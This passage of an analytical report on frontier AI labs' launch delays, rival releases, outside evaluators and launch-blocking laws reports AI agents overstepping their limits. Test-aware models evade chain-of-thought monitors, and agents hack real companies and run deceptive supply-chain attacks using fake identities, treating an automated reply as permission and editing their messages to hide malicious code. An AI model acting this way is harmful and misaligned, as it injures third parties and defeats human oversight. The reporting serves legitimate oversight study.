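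The timing is also imprecise. A move from November to January could mean a delay of anywhere from under five weeks to thirteen, depending on the exact days. Anthropic says the delay is at least six weeks, but it did not publish the original date in advance. Anthropic also decides when its progress is satisfactory. Amodei says the company will wait longer if necessary, but an outsider could not tell whether a start in January was justified or premature.

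thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not pace the frontier on its own, apart from admitting embedded evaluators. He also thinks that it plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. On his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. The November measures go somewhat further than that, since Anthropic adopted them without waiting for its competitors. But a company with that plan will find it hard to extend them for long.

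### What the wait might cost

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If that means the third quarter, when revenue was $16.96 billion, those models brought in about $1 billion a week. A six-week delay would cost less than the $6 billion they earn in that time, because many customers would keep paying for existing models. It could still be expensive if a rival launched something better in the meantime.

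Amodei calls the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which had studied Anthropic from the inside that autumn, estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks at the previous year's pace.

But the delay stops only one part of that progress. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic can still improve its existing models through RL training. It may also be able to serve customers with some of the chips reserved for pretraining. Any lost sales will probably come later, when the next model would otherwise have been on the market.

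### Why the rise in the shares proves little

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise alone does not show that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing, or that they approved of it.

But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reported the plan soon after the company's stock market debut on November 19, so some investors had probably bought in advance. Even so, the shares were up only about 7% in the morning, and more than half of the rise came as the close approached. That pattern fits index buying but doesn't prove it.

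MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* gives another possible reason, an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's annualized revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. The article lists the pretraining delay as bad news.

Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reports that this passage drew attention and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Investors may have bought Anthropic shares because they thought Claude could hurt other software companies, so the rise in Anthropic's share price doesn't show that waiting cost the company little or that the market rewards caution.

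### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the measures would slow AI development. Lifland reports that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can use what it learns when pretraining starts.

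In the same forecasting model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again each time a new AI model advances the frontier. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These figures are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique.

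The estimate leaves out part of what Anthropic wants from the delay. If better security stops someone from stealing the next model's weights, that is a benefit regardless of how many days the delay adds to a forecast. Lifland's group still considers the measures far too small. It thinks many years of slower development are necessary and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal.

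### Whose word to take

Tech Trenches focuses on how the 14-day wait would be enforced, comparing it to a file of written rules that a coding agent can ignore. Anthropic itself decides what counts as research on abilities, which must wait, and what counts as safety research, which need not. The essay says an evaluator could judge that distinction, but Tech Trenches points out that the essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which jobs used the new model. Such a log would be an easy improvement, and embedded evaluators could inspect it without making Anthropic's research public.

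The same critic notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept coming close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. This is weak evidence of a marketing plan, because Anthropic had launches on four dates between July and November and a share sale, and would have struggled to publish an essay that wasn't close to one of them.

thezvi is more troubled by Amodei's promise to stop if he ever came to believe that Anthropic could not build AI safely. He sees no explanation of why Amodei believes it can, or of how the company would discover that it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. A clear answer would show whether competition is the main thing stopping Anthropic from waiting longer, or whether it would want to continue anyway.

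Some industry critics objected from the other side. The partisan blog Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calling Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He was criticizing the proposed law, which he thinks would give officials too much power and help established companies shut out new ones. Another critic quoted there complained that Google was not slowing down.

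## Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek: what rivals did in the meantime

The complaint that Google was not slowing down was accurate. Google put four new Gemini 4 models on sale between October 13 and November 18, 2026. Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had made no general promise to slow down, and the better their models were, the more customers OpenAI and Anthropic risked losing by waiting. Google's launches were consistent with Demis Hassabis's position in January, when he supported a pause only if every competitor joined it.

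### A break-in that Google did not announce

In May 2026, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test. Irregular, an Israeli security firm, was running the test for Google in an environment that should have had no internet access. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Irregular had asked the model to obtain information from a fictional company's software, but a real company had the same name. The model guessed a password and got into the real company's service. In the other two cases, it used login details it found in public online repositories.

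Google says the model stopped each time, once it identified the company as real. If so, it behaved better than Anthropic's Mythos 5, which wrongly concluded that the real internet was a simulation. But by then Google's model had already used a guessed password or someone else's credentials, so whether it stopped depended on it detecting the mistake.

Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face came to light. Google made sure the three companies knew, but it did not tell the public until September 18, when The Wall Street Journal reported the story. Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google thought its safety checks had worked as intended.

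The second argument is weak. The model may have stopped itself, but the test environment failed, and Google learned of the failure two months later from its contractor. Disclosure also helps other developers, since OpenAI's admission had prompted Anthropic to look for breaches of its own.

Staying quiet also spared Google some pressure. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic pause development after they disclosed their incidents, and Google had disclosed nothing. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3.7 Flash card August 13 and the Gemini 3.8 Flash card September 2. Both dates fall in the seven weeks or so between Irregular's warning and Google's confirmation, so customers could read about these models before the breaches were public.

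### Thirteen days of restricted access

Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, two days after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that, to keep hackers from misusing Argon, Google was giving it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts.

This group belonged to Google's Fairwind programme. Google vets each organisation and admits only approved teams, which may not share or resell their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that these teams and Google's internal teams got Argon without its restrictions on hacking. Before a wider release, Google wanted to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads),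 its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and its sandboxes.

On October 13, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. In practice, consumers had to be paying subscribers. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that Google had said from the start that paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access first.

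The 13 days therefore look more like the first stage of a planned launch than a decision to hold one back. Google had not announced a date for the second stage, so it could wait longer if the early testers found something bad, but it hadn't said which results would make it wait. Thirteen days also gave defenders little time to repair software, compared with the nine weeks Anthropic's partners had between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5.

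Google also dropped a model that year, moving on to Gemini 4 Argon without releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro as planned, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. The article mentions no safety problem. Companies also abandon models for reasons unrelated to safety, so a cancellation is evidence of caution only if the company explains what went wrong.

### What Google published about Argon's risks

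Google released a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report with Argon. The card has the same date as the wider release, a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose card came about three weeks late.

The main finding, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several of its capability thresholds. "Unmitigated" means without the safeguards that Google adds. The thresholds cover:

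- substantial help to people planning high-impact cyberattacks
- information that could help someone cause severe harm with biology
- enough stealth and awareness of its situation for the model to undermine human oversight

The phrase "may be approaching" is hard to check because it could describe a model that is still below the threshold. Readers also can't tell what Google would have done differently if Argon had clearly crossed one. Google says it added new safeguards in response, and that attacks by its own testers "satisfied required launch thresholds", a phrase that did not reassure thezvi.

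Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a good standard for such documents. Readers should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. thezvi found that Google's report often fell short at the first step because it gave scores without enough information to interpret them. He also noticed that Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead.

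Argon was also much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models. It could often defeat monitors that read its chain of thought if it had a reason to, but defeating them made it worse at hard tasks, which offers some protection. Google says it avoids training the model against these monitors because that could teach it to hide its reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent outside testing for chemical and biological weapons, hacking and manipulation. It also concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating it end to end. Google's engineers were already using Argon heavily by then. The company said, in Digital Trends and elsewhere, that the model had helped increase the number of code changes its agents submitted by more than 35%. Google got this benefit while restricting outside access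 to the model.

Google's safety framework forbids broad deployment until an internal body has approved a safety case, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies. The Future of Life Institute has noted that it is unclear whether that body could overrule top executives. thezvi thinks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have so far made reasonable decisions in practice, but complains that none of them will commit to anything. They run many tests and then judge the results as a whole, which works only if the people judging take the purpose of the rules seriously.

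### Three more models in nine days

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful model, on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster model for everyday work, was out by November 13. Google introduced the third model, Gemini 4 Neon, on November 18 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

Neon matched or beat Carbon in Google's first tests while running three times as fast and costing 60% less, according to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*. Neon also replaced Argon in the Gemini app's menu. Seven weeks earlier, Argon had been too risky for general release. Google kept one restriction, reserving a cybersecurity version of Neon for Fairwind members.

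Google also said Hydrogen took up to 81% fewer excessive actions when working as an agent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen Model For Faster AI Task Handling*. Newsbricks' *Google Debuts Gemini 4 Neon* gives Neon's rate of misaligned actions as 0.09% in Google's internal tests, which would be 900 in a million if the rate held in ordinary use. Customers can't tell whether that rate is good without knowing how serious the actions were or how hard Google tried to provoke them.

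### What customers could buy instead

When Google unveiled Argon, Hindustan Times reported how several models compared. The Vals Index measures performance on finance, programming, legal and tax work, and CWE-bench measures how well a model repairs security flaws.

| Model | Developer | Vals Index | CWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 68.9% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 67.0% | 67% |
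| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.1% | 68% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 58.2% | 55% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 55.0% | 68% |

Google was the most immediate threat to OpenAI's business. Engadget reported that Google's Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on a broader index, at 60% of the cost per task. Argon was on sale for five weeks before OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready to replace the model it had cancelled, so some customers who wanted a better model than GPT-6 Astra in October could get one from Google.

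Meta and xAI were further behind on office work and less likely to win those customers. But xAI's Grok 4.7 tied for first at repairing security flaws. Repairing flaws and exploiting them are different skills, but they overlap, so a company that trails in the market can still have a model that needs careful testing.

### Meta's delay

Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Irregular had run that test too. According to ETV Bharat, Meta said the model had not escaped from a secure test environment or carried out an advanced cyberattack. This suggests a less serious case than OpenAI's, but a model can do harm with a simple attack, as Gemini could have done with a guessed password.

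In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The two statements are consistent, because a joint slowdown may seem unnecessary if each company fixes its own models before launch.

This works best for faults that would hurt Meta itself, such as an agent that breaks into its customers' accounts, and less well for faults that would mainly harm strangers. A delay that Meta chooses is also weak evidence of whether it would accept a longer one that the public needed. To judge how much Meta gave up by delaying Muse, outsiders would need to know the original launch date and what Meta changed while it waited.

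### Safety testing at xAI and DeepSeek

xAI's owner, Elon Musk, publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down in September, but xAI did not match Anthropic's later delays with a general commitment of its own. Its reporting had improved since Grok 4, whose model card came out six weeks after the launch. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, covers malicious use and loss of control. It also assesses whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking or harmful manipulation.

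These are largely the same dangers that Google tests for, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI for using such test results to decide whether to release a model.

DeepSeek published even less. The documentation for its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, reported no safety testing. The company may have tested the model privately, but outsiders had no results to examine. The F grades DeepSeek received from the Future of Life Institute half a year later suggest that its public commitments had not improved much.

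Testing before release matters more for DeepSeek than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because DeepSeek releases open weights. As with gpt-oss, anyone who downloads such a model can train away its refusals, and DeepSeek can't withdraw it after an incident. DeepSeek also can't restrict the model's hacking abilities to approved defenders, the way Google does through Fairwind.

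### Six weeks out of a four-month lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. If Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushed back the launch of its next model by the full six weeks, and open developers kept their pace, a four-month lead would shrink by roughly a third, to about eleven weeks.

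That would be expensive, because a company earns the most from a new ability before others offer it, especially for free. But the loss may be smaller than it first appears. Open developers sometimes learn from the answers of released models, so holding a model back could slow them too. Customers may also prefer a hosted model for its convenience and support, even after an open one has caught up.

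The gap also limits how much good a delay can do. If Anthropic had kept Mythos-class models off general sale for longer, it would have kept them away from more attackers, but it would not necessarily have postponed GLM-5.3, the open model that nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws by October. (Four months is an estimate of the general gap, and the gap in hacking ability may be longer or shorter.)

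A careless rival can also directly weaken another company's promises. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes an exception for when rivals are less careful, and an open model as capable as GLM-5.3 could give OpenAI grounds to consider using that exception.

For decisions about a single launch, though, Google probably matters more than DeepSeek. OpenAI and Anthropic could wait six weeks and still be ahead of the best open models, but Google had a competitive model ready two days after OpenAI cancelled its own.

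## Outside testers: government institutes and evaluators inside the labs

Most of the test results in the cases so far came from the company that wanted to sell the model. Outsiders have also run tests, some at government institutes with a copy of the model and, since the autumn of 2026, some inside the company. They have found faults that the developers' own tests did not show, but none of them can block a launch.

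### The terms of an outside test

Outside testers need an agreement with the developer to get access to a model before its release. The developer can switch off the model's safeguards, which shows the most the model could do for someone who got past them, or leave them on, which shows what an ordinary customer could do. The UK's AI Security Institute often tests with the misuse classifiers off, so its most alarming results usually don't apply to the product on sale.

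The developer also decides whether the tester can read the model's chain of thought and how long the test can last. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, while a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026, according to METR.

Publication causes the most friction. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, carrying a Reuters investigation, describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. More often the company redacts the report. Lucas Sato of METR said the group's 2025 report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on August 1, six days before the launch. He said none of these omissions affected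 METR's conclusions.

The developer then decides what to do with the findings. It can fix the fault, add a restriction, delay the launch or go ahead anyway.

### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is a research body, not a regulator, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Until 2025, both had "AI Safety Institute" in their names. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and that autumn they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

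CAISI does not license models. The government used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, and CAISI's role was to test the safeguards. In July, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

The British institute has usually published its results after the model was already on sale.

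| Model | Launch | Institute's report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 22, 2024 | November 19, 2024 | 28 days |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | December 18, 2024 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | 25 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 14 days |

The institute had tested all four models before launch, so the developers could learn of problems in time, but customers and other outsiders could not. Evaluators can publish at least a summary sooner, as METR did for Claude Opus 5.5 on the day Anthropic launched it.

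The latest of these reports concerned Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The institute gave each model one goal, to take control of the Windows systems in the research department. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had expected the test to challenge models for months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

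The test was easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no people or AI responding to an intrusion, and one important Windows defence was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the product had stricter limits on risky cybersecurity help.

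Delaying GPT-6.2 Astra because of this result would have achieved little by itself. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September and could break into the same network, more slowly and at a median cost of $429.

### Repairs and restrictions

DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quotes a British minister as saying that the institute works with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before people use the systems widely. It also reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But they still found one in every system they tested, as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports. The institute said that the differences between systems usually depended on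 how much effort the company had put into its defences. The figures don't show how much of the improvement the institute's own findings caused.

Individual fixes are easier to trace. In 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. METR made recommendations about OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss and later published the company's response. In three weeks at Anthropic, METR found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research then did a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. It led to the warning about hidden actions, which OpenAI says it has since addressed.

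Launches that were clearly delayed by an outside tester's finding are much harder to find, partly because a company can often repair a software flaw in a day and doesn't need to delay the launch. Forbidden behavior by the model itself is harder to fix, because the developer may have to retrain the model.

### What OpenAI knew about GPT-6 Astra

The institute found such behaviour in GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that used no live systems and had OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. In such an attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers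 and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

The institute's test setup may explain part of the result. Astra often sent a request for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never sent such requests. But even when the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local systems, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

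In OpenAI's honeypot, based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol attacked forbidden systems in more than half of cases and Astra in none. In the institute's test, Astra did worse than Sol. Some of the difference arises because a more skilled model completes more of the attacks it starts, but the institute also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often. OpenAI's improvement on one kind of forbidden attack had apparently not carried over to another.

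OpenAI almost certainly knew about this behaviour when it launched the model. The institute tested the model before the public release, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* described the evaluation well before the institute's September 28 report. It is less clear whether OpenAI already had the final percentages on September 3.

OpenAI could still launch Astra after this finding because its release conditions allowed other safeguards to compensate for a model that exceeded its authorization. The institute noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block these attacks, but said that sandboxes and monitoring might also be necessary and could become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's conditions set no maximum rate for unauthorized attacks, so nobody outside the company could say whether 29.2% was too high.

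### Attacks on real people during the institute's own test

Earlier in the summer, the institute had seen similar behaviour on the real internet. On July 28 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless.

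Across 122 runs with seven models, the institute found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 runs. One of those 10 runs used GPT-5.6 Sol. The report's figures imply that the other nine all used Mythos 5, which would mean that model took unauthorized actions in about a fifth of its 43 runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

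The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools and had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within its limits. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still misbehaved.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. The institute found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented harm. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. That alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the test as it ran.

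The agents' unauthorized actions began on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had already stopped all its own cyber evaluations but did not say so publicly until July 30. The institute admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It has since tightened its network controls and is adding live monitoring. A second outside tester reported similar incidents on the same day as the institute, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

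Giving a model to more outside testers therefore creates more chances for a badly designed test to let the model harm third parties. Attackers can also target the testers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Evaluators with a desk and a login

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's own systems, so it doesn't need a separate copy of the model. On September 12 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI agreed to match the pledge. Apollo Research's four-month stay at OpenAI resulted from a later agreement.

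That month, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. METR followed on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits.

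Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions | None named yet |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | The evaluator, subject to redactions | METR |

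SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the second and third levels, an evaluator can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what the company removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic has agreed in advance which kinds of redaction are allowed, and that METR staff on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work.

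This kind of access could answer some of the questions left open by Anthropic's and OpenAI's delays. An embedded evaluator could see the planned launch date before the company moved it, and could check whether staff kept using a model that was supposed to be paused. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to verify whether it keeps its safety commitments. This would be a real improvement for the 14-day wait, which sceptics complained nobody would check.

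The public benefits only if evaluators can report what they find. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". The Indian Express reports that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. By October 8 Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

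Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. That seems to conflict with Amodei's promise, at least for SecureBio. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports. The companies have reason to worry about leaks, since an evaluator may later work at a rival. They have discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, which would protect trade secrets but could make staff less willing to speak openly. METR has asked for private interviews.

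### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 5 report is the best example so far of what deep access can reveal and how much of that the public gets to see. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that this project began before the embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it.

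METR estimated that Anthropic's current rate of improvement is twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

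METR estimated Anthropic's speedup at 1.9, higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier, partly because METR included models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Someone who looked only at launches would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving. METR had already argued in January 2025 that testing before public deployment is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only the company's staff are using it.

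Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. With the GPT-5 report, METR could say that the missing passages made no difference to its conclusions. This time it said the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. METR also reported, with little confidence, that it saw no major obstacle that would slow progress over the next 12 months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so readers can't judge the claim.

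McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a reasonable argument for removing some details, but a company could use it to withhold almost any evidence about its research. A government institute or a second evaluator could have checked the full version without making it public.

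METR's report may also bear on Anthropic's own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by thezvi, wrote that from her reading of both, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. McCandlish promised a separate report on where the company stands. Anthropic therefore still decides whether it has crossed the threshold, even after an outsider with unusual access has suggested it has. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 four days after METR's report.

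METR has had more visible influence on what Anthropic writes. It reviewed the section of the company's February risk report on risks from Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its updated review. By then Anthropic had given Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, to its Glasswing partners.

### Who pays, and who can say no

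METR takes no payment from the companies for its assessments. It relies on donations, and its supporters committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But companies give it free access to their models and free usage, Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR could pay for the usage itself, but only the companies can grant the access, and a company unhappy with a report could decline to take part in the next one.

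This dependence may already affect what METR publishes. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on abilities or safety, though it stands by its conclusions. Customers choosing between two models, or regulators deciding which company to worry about, would want those comparisons. According to a reader's comment on the report, a footnote says that companies could leave the process silently at any time and that METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

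Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. It earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. It also expects to invest at least $1 billion jointly with Anthropic over five years to expand this kind of evaluation. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator with a large joint investment and customers who use the same models will struggle to look independent, even if its staff do careful work.

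The British institute doesn't need the companies' money, but it needs their cooperation to test a model before launch. Once an open-weight model has been released, testers don't need anyone's permission. METR, for example, assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without either company's involvement. But testing after release is too late to hold a model back.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Regulators choose the examiners and can order a bank to change what it is doing, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself. If METR's six employees concluded that a model was unsafe to launch, they could publish that conclusion, but they couldn't stop Anthropic from launching it.

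## Laws and agreements that could stop a launch

Evaluators inside a company can advise against a launch, but only a public authority can forbid it. By December 2026, the European Union had given the European Commission, its executive body, the power to take a dangerous model off the market. No US state with a law on frontier models (the most advanced ones) had created such a power, and Congress had passed no law on the safety of these models. Nevertheless, the US government had used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market in June.

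The table covers the laws that governments have adopted and the voluntary arrangements in the United States.

| Instrument | Is testing compulsory? | Who tests? | Who else can block a launch? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Indirectly, through the company's own safety framework | The developer | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
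| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Indirectly, as in California | The developer | Nobody | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Indirectly, with annual audits from 2028 | The developer, and an auditor that it pays | Nobody | Civil penalties |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | A programme led by the National Security Agency | Nobody | None |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | The company, with an outside auditor | Nobody | None |

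### What Europe can order

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

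A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Those who sign it agree to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each new model and to use independent evaluators. They can skip the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

Developers do not need the Commission's approval to launch a model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that refuses. This power is most useful after a launch, and it covers only the European market.

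The fine is large enough to affect a launch decision. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, more than twice the $650 million that the company in the earlier hypothetical example gained by launching early. The American state penalties would barely affect that company's decision.

### Which incidents a company must report

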